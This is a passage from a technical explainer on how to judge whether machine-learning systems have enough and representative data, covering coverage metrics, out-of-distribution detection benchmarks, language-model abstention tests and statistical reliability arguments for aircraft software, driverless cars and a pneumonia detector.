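The test becomes too sensitive on large datasets because χ² is multiplied by n, the number of rows. Suppose half the rows should fall in the lower half of a range, but 50.5% do. With 300 rows, χ² is 0.03, well below the rejection limit of 3.84. With 1.97 million rows, it is 197, so the test rejects the data over a difference that hardly matters. In the study, the test rejected even the time to closest approach, which the simulations had made almost perfectly uniform. The test also assumes that rows are independent, but rows recorded moments apart in the same simulated encounter are closely related.

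Stefani and colleagues replaced the test with two measures of how large the difference is. The first, Cramér's V, is √(χ²/n). Dividing by n removes the effect of sample size, so V is 0.01 in the example however many rows there are. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the observed distribution from the target, which is especially sensitive to empty bins that should contain data. They set failure limits of 0.40 for V and 0.50 for the divergence.

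| Measurement | Assumed target | Bins filled | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | Bell curve | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own climb rate | Bell curve | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Distance to other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
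| Bearing | Uniform | 99% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | Uniform | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

Data can be nearly complete but far from representative. The altitude data filled 90% of the bins but were bunched within about 500 feet of zero, while the target was spread across 2,800 feet on either side of zero.

However, the published values of V do not seem to match the formula. For the time to closest approach, a V of 0.0013 with 1.97 million rows implies a χ² of about 3. With 100 bins, the test rejects only when χ² is above about 123, yet Stefani and colleagues report that it rejected this measurement. Their discussion also mentions dividing by the degrees of freedom (one less than the number of bins), which would make each V about ten times smaller. If they did this, the printed formula gives relative altitude a V of about 1.7, and the same four measurements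 fail on both measures.

The targets are also uncertain, because Stefani and colleagues based them on expert judgement rather than records of real flights. They acknowledge that the bell curve for altitude may be too broad, since realistic encounters mostly involve small differences in altitude. The method also checks each measurement separately, so the maintenance firm could have the right share of wet panels and the right share of night photographs but no photographs of wet panels at night.

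### Hulls, density and distance

Dividing measurements into bins is somewhat arbitrary, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Geometric measures treat each example as a point and indicate whether a new input lies near or among those points.

The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the examples. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band would make around them. With few measurements, it can include gaps where there are no examples. If the firm photographs panels from one metre and from three metres, the hull includes two metres, although the firm took no photographs from that distance.

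When each input has many measurements, the hull has the opposite fault and excludes nearly every new input. The hull of 2,000 photographs has at most 1,999 dimensions. If each photograph has 10,000 pixels, the hull is like an infinitely thin sheet in a room, and independent noise in the pixels is enough to put a new photograph outside it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the hull of the training data. Networks still classify many such inputs correctly, so being outside the hull is weak evidence that an answer will be wrong.

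Other measures use the space around each example. One method adds up the volumes of spheres centered on the examples, but the result depends on the chosen radius and can exceed 100% when spheres overlap. Estimating the density of examples at each point avoids this double counting and can locate areas with few examples.

Scientists who make environmental maps have linked distance to measured error. A model might predict soil moisture across a continent from a few hundred sampled sites, using measurements such as rainfall and altitude. Meyer and Pebesma, in *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020), proposed marking the "area of applicability", where the model's cross-validated error can be expected to hold. The method has three steps:

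1. For each place on the map, find the distance to the most similar training site, measured in rainfall, altitude and so on instead of kilometres.
2. Divide it by the average distance between training sites to get a dissimilarity index.
3. Compute the same index for the training sites, and exclude places whose index is unusually high by comparison.

*waywiser* (2023), a software package that includes the method, gives the threshold as the 75th percentile of the training values plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.2 and 0.4, the threshold is 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.7.

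Cross-validation links the area to the model's error. As *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) explains, a place is outside the area if it is more dissimilar than anything observed during cross-validation. The area therefore depends on the choice of folds. Meyer and Pebesma illustrate this with 500 training points clustered around 50 locations. If the folds are random, most held-out points have a close neighbour in the training data, so the measured error applies only to places that are similarly close. Leaving out whole clusters, as the firm has to leave out whole panels, tests the model at greater distances.

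The method is more useful than the hull because it shows which error estimate applies where. But it assumes, without proving, that the estimate holds throughout the area. One isolated training example can also bring everything near it inside the area, so the CAST software can report the local density of training data.

### Gaps along factors nobody listed

All these measures depend on how someone chose to describe the data. Suppose the firm takes the six photographs that cover all 16 pairs of light, surface and panel, for two-way coverage of 100%. It then learns that its customers use two brands of paint and that all six photographs show the same one. Adding paint as a fourth factor raises the number of pairs to 30, of which the photographs cover 23. Coverage falls to 77%, although neither the photographs nor the detector has changed.

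Cody and colleagues knew to add the region factor in the rotated-digit experiment because they had rotated the images themselves. A firm whose detector fails on one brand of paint does not know in advance which factor to add.

Learned features reduce this dependence but do not remove it. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) describes a method that compresses images into a few learned variables, divides each variable into k equally likely sections and requires a test for every combination of sections. Testers don't have to list the factors, but they also don't control what the variables represent. Training an autoencoder only on daytime photographs gives it no incentive to encode the difference between day and night, because that difference never occurs in its data. Features from a network trained on a much wider range of pictures would probably distinguish night from day, but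 they might still not distinguish two similar brands of paint.

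## Controlled experiments: detecting unfamiliar inputs

A firm that can't list every gap in its data could still check each new photograph and send the unfamiliar ones to an inspector. Engineers call a program that does this a runtime monitor. The impossibility proofs rule out a monitor that works for every kind of unfamiliar input, but experiments can show how well a particular monitor detects a particular kind.

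### The standard experiment

Researchers train a network on one data set, mix test pictures from that set with pictures from another, and measure how well a monitor separates the two. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) standardized this experiment for about 40 methods. In one version, they trained a network on 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, then mixed 9,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures with pictures of other things. Researchers call the unfamiliar pictures "near" if they differ only subtly from the familiar ones, such as the bottles and apples in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes. They call them "far" if they differ obviously, such as handwritten digits.

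The monitor gives each picture a score that is higher for less familiar pictures, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Most papers report two measures of its performance. The first is the area under the ROC curve (AUC, usually written AUROC in this field), the probability that a random unfamiliar picture scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5.

The second is FPR@95, the false-positive rate when the true-positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which class counts as positive, which varies between papers. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) counts familiar pictures as positive. The threshold is set so that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar pictures, and FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar pictures it also accepts. Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar pictures as positive, so their threshold flags 95% of unfamiliar pictures,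 and FPR@95 is the share of familiar pictures that set off a false alarm.

The two definitions of FPR@95 can give very different values. Suppose 90% of unfamiliar pictures score above every familiar one, and the other 10% score below every familiar one. The AUC is 0.9. FPR@95 is 10% by the first definition but 100% by the second, because catching 95% of the unfamiliar pictures means rejecting all the familiar ones. The results below use the first definition, under the name "share missed at 5% false alarms".

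### Five ways to score a picture

The last layer of a classifier gives each class k a number z_k, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j).

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the highest of these probabilities is low. Another raises an alarm when the energy, −ln Σ exp(z_j), is high, where the z_j are the logits. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a picture with logits of 5 and 1 has the same top probability (98.2%) as a picture with logits of 2 and −2. Their energies are −5.02 and −2.02, so the energy monitor gives the second picture a higher score.

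Two other monitors use the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the logits. One finds the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data and computes the Mahalanobis distance from the new picture's features h to the closest of these centres:

score = the smallest value over all classes of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within classes, so the score measures distance relative to the usual spread. A difference of two units adds 4 to the score in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 where it is 4. The other monitor uses the distance to the k-th nearest training example. It doesn't require each class to form a single cluster, but it has to store the features of every training example.

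The fifth approach trains several networks separately and measures how much they disagree:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction), where H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

If two networks both give "damage" a probability of 50%, the photograph is ambiguous to both, but their disagreement is zero because their predictions match. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement is 0.64, close to its maximum of 0.69.

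Zhang and colleagues compared the first four monitors, with these AUCs:

| Monitor | CIFAR-10, subtle | CIFAR-10, obvious | ImageNet, subtle | ImageNet, obvious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Distance to class centres | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Distance to nearest examples | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Measuring an input's distance to the nearest training examples worked best on small images. When ImageNet inputs differed only subtly from the training data, it did worse than the much simpler method of using the model's highest class probability, and measuring distance to class centres was barely better than guessing. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) report in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that later work largely fixed the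 problem with class-centre distances by normalizing the features first.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 monitors on a much stronger ImageNet network. For each set of unfamiliar pictures, the table gives the best result any monitor achieved on each measure.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Number | Missed at 5% false alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.998 |
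| OpenImage-O (varied objects) | 17,632 | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| NINCO (checked by hand) | 5,879 | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD (checked by hand) | 31,802 | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 0.842 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a user would have to choose a monitor before seeing the results.

The last set comes from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. Annotators re-examined pictures that fitted none of the 1,000 classes and kept those they could confidently identify as something else. One shows a Denison barb, a fish originally labelled as an electric ray. Someone had already mislabelled every picture in the set, so it is probably harder than the inputs most systems will encounter. It is still a useful test for the firm, because its most dangerous unfamiliar photographs may be those that look like ordinary panels.

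The labels "near" and "far" don't reliably indicate how hard unfamiliar inputs are to detect. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists the wildlife photographs of iNaturalist as near to ImageNet, while Zhang and colleagues list them as far. The best monitor missed almost none of the plants in the table, which come from iNaturalist.

Changing the network can matter more than changing the monitor. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its FPR@95 is 0% for handwritten digits and 37.3% for CIFAR-100. With ImageNet as the familiar data, it is 60.9% for NINCO, far worse than the 16.9% in the table. The choice of monitor also depends on how the network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 monitors on 56 differently trained versions of one network, and no monitor was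 best for all of them.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which monitors would suit a network from the geometry of its features, without using any unfamiliar examples. They tested the predictor on a type of network not used to build it. Compared with always using the strongest single monitor, the predictor's shortlists reduced the shortfall from the best possible choice by 55% to 80%. However, the researchers scored each shortlist by its best monitor, and the firm would still have to pick one from the list.

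### The 2025 critique

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a better score can't establish whether an input came from a different population, because a classifier learns only what helps it tell its own classes apart. Top probability and energy measure uncertainty between the known classes, and distance monitors measure whether the network's features for that input are unusual.

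In one experiment, a network learned to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost entirely. Distance to class centres detected the dogs with an AUC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The damage detector might similarly ignore the weave of carbon fibre, because the weave never helped it to tell dents from sound paint.

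Sometimes the features do contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but nobody knows which directions in feature space show it. When Li and colleagues used unfamiliar examples to pick the most useful directions, the class-centre monitor's AUC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The directions that helped with one unfamiliar data set made results worse on others. A firm could not choose directions this way without examples of its future unfamiliar inputs.

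A network can be uncertain about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a network is rightly unsure which label to give them, even though they are familiar. Top probability and similar scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about familiar pictures. Across 14 networks, monitors based on the logits missed an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures at a 5% false-alarm rate.

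Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies:

- Ensembles measure epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate. A million more photographs of painted metal would make separately trained detectors agree more, but carbon fibre would be just as unfamiliar. In an experiment with three classes, detection did get worse as the training set grew. That experiment modelled uncertainty only in a network's last layer, so it is weaker evidence about ensembles of whole networks, which can fit the same data and still differ elsewhere.
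- Adding an "unseen" class works if its training examples resemble what arrives later. A network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "unseen", correctly flagged bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
- Modelling the density of familiar data can also fail. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density, and its AUC is 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below zero gives larger values lower densities throughout, and its AUC is 0.92.

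### Replies to the critique

The 2026 benchmark results partly support both sides. The best monitor on a strong network missed 16.9% of the unfamiliar inputs in NINCO, a far lower rate than the average Li and colleagues reported for logit-based monitors on older networks. But every monitor missed more than half of those in Fi-ImageNet-1k.

Another result from Rozumnyi and colleagues suggests why. They used networks that match pictures with text to compare each picture with the names of the 1,000 known classes and a list of other names. If a picture matched the other names better, they flagged it as unfamiliar. With about 19,600 extra names written by a language model, the best network missed 51.3% of Fi-ImageNet-1k. When they supplied the true names of the unfamiliar objects, it missed only 6.0%. The network could recognize the objects, but only when given their names, which is close to what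 Li and colleagues found for features.

Some apparent failures of monitors come from badly built tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) reports a monitor that scored an AUC of 0.326 on scanned documents, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The "unfamiliar" documents were memos, but the training data also contained memos. After he removed those from the training data and retrained the network, the AUC rose to 0.911. He calls this finding complementary to the critique. A check of 24 standard benchmark pairs found no sign that the mistake is common. Even in corrected tests, a classifier given labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs could separate them better than any monitor fitted only to familiar ones.

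In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue instead that a monitor should reject inputs that the system gets wrong, whether or not they are unfamiliar. When they moderately brightened CIFAR-10 pictures, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A monitor that flagged every brightened picture would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

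They also simulated a perfect unfamiliarity monitor, which rejects every unfamiliar input and accepts every familiar one. In at least half of their 18 experiments with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because networks also make mistakes on familiar pictures. Real monitors also ranked differently when judged on detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs.

This target is practical because the firm can measure errors on any labelled photograph without deciding what counts as unfamiliar. It also favours simpler monitors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores based on class probabilities were best at catching misclassified familiar pictures, and *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for unfamiliar inputs did worse at predicting failure. A test of failure prediction still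 has to include the right unfamiliar inputs, such as carbon fibre.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

AUC and FPR@95 do not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the value of an alarm does. Suppose 1% of the firm's photographs are unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 10,000 photographs, that gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | All |
|---|---|---|---|
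| Unfamiliar | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, about 14%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.8% with no loss of detection. If 20% of the photographs were unfamiliar instead, 80% of the original monitor's alarms would be real.

Whether 14% is acceptable depends on the effort and consequences of checking each alarm. A person can check 575 photographs in far less time than 10,000, but inspectors who find nothing strange in six alarms out of seven may stop looking carefully. Some of the 495 false alarms may also be useful, if they include familiar photographs that the damage detector got wrong.

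The same numbers strengthen the case for predicting failure. With a 3% error rate on the 9,900 familiar photographs, the detector gets 297 of them wrong. Even if it also gets all 100 unfamiliar photographs wrong, a monitor that perfectly identifies unfamiliar photographs would catch only 100 of the 397 errors, or about 25%.

### Monitors built from few examples

The monitor itself can be short of data. Its class centres are averages of training features, so a different sample would have put them elsewhere. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured this by redrawing the reference examples at random 200 times. For a monitor based on ordinary distance to the nearest class centre, the standard deviation of a picture's score is approximately

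σ / √n,

where n is the number of reference examples in the nearest class and σ is the spread of that class in the picture's direction. The chance that another sample would reverse the monitor's verdict is then roughly the chance that a normal variable falls more than (distance from threshold) / (standard deviation) below its mean.

The formula was tested on pictures of seven kinds of skin lesion, with 80 to 4,693 reference examples per class. If σ is 1 and a score lies 0.1 from the threshold, the chance that the verdict reverses is 19% with 80 examples and practically zero with 4,693. A stable verdict can still be wrong, for instance if the features of dogs and cats overlap.

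The distance score poorly predicts which verdicts are unstable. Very strange pictures get the highest scores, but their verdicts tend to change least. In Lee and Kang's tests, abstaining on the cases such a score marked as uncertain was worse than abstaining at random.

A pretrained network reduces the amount of data a monitor needs. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.890 for a monitor fitted to 1% of the ImageNet training images, about a dozen per class, and 0.886 for one fitted to all of them. But the networks that supplied the monitor's features and logits were not limited to that 1% in their own training. The result is therefore encouraging only for firms that can start from a good pretrained network, and doesn't apply if the network itself must be trained on a dozen images per class.

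The variety of examples also matters. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports tests on brain recordings, starting with 25 people and five segments from each. Adding segments from new people improved detection more than adding the same number from a smaller group. The firm should likewise photograph more panels before taking more pictures of each.

Few-example benchmarks allow as little as one labelled picture per class, and methods usually start from CLIP. CLIP can act as a monitor without any labelled pictures by comparing a picture with the names of the known classes. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists average FPR@95 values of 42.8% and 35.5% for two such methods on four ImageNet tests. A few labelled pictures often improve detection, according to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), although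 methods need safeguards against overfitting. Differences between the newest methods can be small. *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) reports a gain on one data set of 0.27% with one picture per class and 1.12% with eight. Tests on everyday objects also favour CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures that may include few close-ups of aircraft panels.

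The firm also has to choose a threshold. It can do this with familiar photographs alone, by accepting 95% of its calibration set, but that controls only false alarms. To estimate the share of unfamiliar photographs the monitor catches, the firm needs examples of them. Rozumnyi and colleagues note that the standard error of such an estimate is at most 1/(2√n), which is about 2 percentage points for their 655 pictures but 9 points for 30. If the monitor misses six of 30 carbon-fibre photographs, its miss rate could be as high as 35.7%, the same bound as for the detector's damaged panels.

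Setting the threshold on the unfamiliar photographs themselves is also risky when there are few of them. If the firm lowers the threshold until the monitor catches all ten it has, it can be 95% confident only that the monitor will catch at least 74% of similar ones. Those ten photographs give no guarantee for photographs of a new composite material or from a faulty camera.

### Questions that language models should decline

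A language model can abstain by writing that it doesn't know or by asking for a missing detail. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others concern events after the model's training. Many leave out a necessary fact, such as the weight of a dog whose medicine is prescribed per kilogram. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments were correct for 88% of a hand-checked sample.

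The results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on one medical set. Increasing model size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters hardly helped. On questions about recent events, models that answered more of the answerable ones correctly tended to abstain less often when they should have. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average in two models. Their written reasoning sometimes included doubts but ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models contain internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain.

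Kirichenko and colleagues got models to abstain more often with a carefully written system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, though they doubt that this solves the underlying problem. Their scores are out of date, because much stronger models have since replaced those they tested, which included GPT-4o and o1. A firm that wants to use a current model for maintenance questions could test it on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions from its own manuals and count both the wrong answers and the needless refusals.

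## Records of systems in operation

A system in use is exposed to the full range of operating conditions, including combinations missing from the collected images, such as glare, wet paint and a hairline crack together. Its failures are therefore direct evidence of how it performs under those conditions. But dangerous failures are rare in any system fit for use, so a record can cover many years and contain none.

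### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known reliability target for critical systems in passenger aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this target is reasonable. At that rate, a given critical system has about a 10% chance of causing one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

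Under the zero-error rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the target requires three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one system running day and night. The fleet in the example would fly about 100 million hours in its 30-year lifetime, so it would need 30 lifetimes to accumulate that many hours.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the average wait is ten billion hours.

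| Copies running at once | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system rarely receives inputs. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the average wait falls to 1.3 years, but a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second. Someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, which can take longer than running the test.

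A Bayesian calculation leads to the same place. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. A 50% chance of lasting another billion hours requires a record of a billion hours without failure.

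Developers can also repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which repairs had cut one program's chance of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. The fitted trend reached the required rate after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that repairing faults improves reliability more slowly over time because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and each matters less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except another long run without failure.

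### 275 million miles without a death

A car can match human drivers at a much higher failure rate than aviation allows. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, start from the 32,719 people who died on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treat F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ as the chance of a death in any one mile, and assume that miles are independent. The zero-error rule then gives the number of miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no worse than F:

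n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. One death during that time would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Estimating the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving. Injury rates take much less driving to test because injuries are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so fewer than four million injury-free miles would be enough to show a rate no worse than that.

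### What driverless fleets have shown by 2026

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of road, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

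| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance can't explain the difference for any of the three outcomes. Even the smallest count, three serious crashes, has an exact 95% upper limit of about nine, which is only 15% of the human figure.

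The human figures are less certain than the counts of Waymo's own crashes. People do not report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Waymo also counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, and the average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Comparing its rate with the number of human crashes per mile would therefore make Waymo's rate look nearly twice as high relative to human drivers as it is.

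The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and 64 crashes serious enough for a typical driver to report. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The reduction was 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS used fewer miles and included less severe crashes than Waymo's main comparison, so its smaller benefit does not contradict Waymo's result. Both analyses support the conclusion that these cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places.

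Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a difference in deaths, so it publishes no separate figure for them. At the 2013 national rate, human driving would produce about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have a 5.2% chance of causing no deaths over that distance and a 21% chance of causing at most one. The national rate is a rough comparison because it includes motorways and country roads.

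Small numbers of crashes also make the results for single cities less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. The reduction in injury crashes also varies by type. It was 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections and 48% for rear-end crashes.

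### Conservative Bayesian inference

The figure of 275 million miles applies when nothing is known about the cars beforehand. A company that has already tested its cars in simulation, and fitted a simple backup system that can stop them, may want to count that work as evidence of safety. Ordinary Bayesian inference can do this, but it requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate. When the record contains few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of that distribution that nobody can justify.

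In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor only has to state the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer. In the main example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and wants to become 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

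The company's goal is ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, and the human rate is p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The prior least favourable to the claim puts 90% of its probability on ε and 10% just above p, because a record without deaths is least likely at ε among rates that meet the goal, and most likely just above p among rates that exceed p. Rates between ε and p would also satisfy the claim, so this prior gives them no probability.

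After n miles without a death, the odds that the claim is true are

(0.90 / 0.10) × e^((p − ε)n).

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The starting odds are 9 to 1, so the record must raise them by a factor of 2.11, which takes 69 million miles. If the assessor starts only 10% confident, the same formula gives 476 million miles, well above the classical 275 million.

The obvious objection is that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, so passing such a test is weak evidence. It raises the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who started at 95% would need no test driving.

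Zhao and colleagues reply that engineers could justify a strong prior by using a backup system simple enough to verify by conventional methods. They also point out that their method cannot support any claim stronger than the company's goal, however long the record. They are open about their premises, but someone still has to justify the 90% prior, and Littlewood and Strigini show how hard that is. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next project a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. Reaching 90% takes eight successes, and each of those products would have needed proof of its extreme reliability.

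To claim a rate below 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, the 90% assessor needs about 186 million miles if there are no deaths, but 3.9 billion if there is one. After one death, the 90% in the worst prior shifts to the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, one death in 10¹⁵ miles, at which even one death would be extremely unlikely. The required mileage then depends largely on this lower limit, which hardly matters when there are no deaths.

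Zhao and colleagues also warn that the worst prior for one measure, such as the average death rate, can give an overly optimistic answer for another, such as confidence in a limit. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when an assessor doubts that failures are independent, more operation without failure can eventually reduce the assessor's confidence.

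### New versions and new places

These calculations all assume that the system stays the same, but developers keep retraining learned systems. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test results support a reliability claim only for the software version that produced them, so developers would have to start collecting evidence again after every update.

Zhao and colleagues examine a compromise for the case where version A has driven the 69 million miles and the company has some confidence that version B is no more dangerous.

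| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death for B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is more than A needed, because the calculation for A started from 90% confidence in a very low death rate, whereas the one for B starts only from the comparison with A. The same calculation applies when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city, so being 80% sure that the roads there are no more dangerous helps surprisingly little.

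Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, on the grounds that splitting them would leave too few for each. The pooled data are suitable for estimating how the service has affected road safety so far, but they are weaker evidence about the current release, which might be better or worse than the average.

The company also chooses where its cars drive. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, where it has driven little, and none of its cities gets appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. A record from five mostly warm cities cannot be used to set an upper limit on the crash rate in a Minnesota winter.

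### A pneumonia detector at a third hospital

A medical model can perform worse on images from hospitals it was not trained on. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (112,120 images) and Mount Sinai Hospital (42,396). Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on 3,807 images from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

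The network had probably learned, in part, to recognize the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images but 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so a rule based only on an image's source would have scored 0.861 on the combined data. Neural networks could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the images. This shortcut raised the score in internal tests but did not help on images from Indiana. Testing on more images from the original two sources would have given a more precise estimate of the same misleading score.

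The external test was also short of data, since only about 1% of the Indiana images, or roughly 38, showed pneumonia. The AUC clearly fell, but its 95% interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

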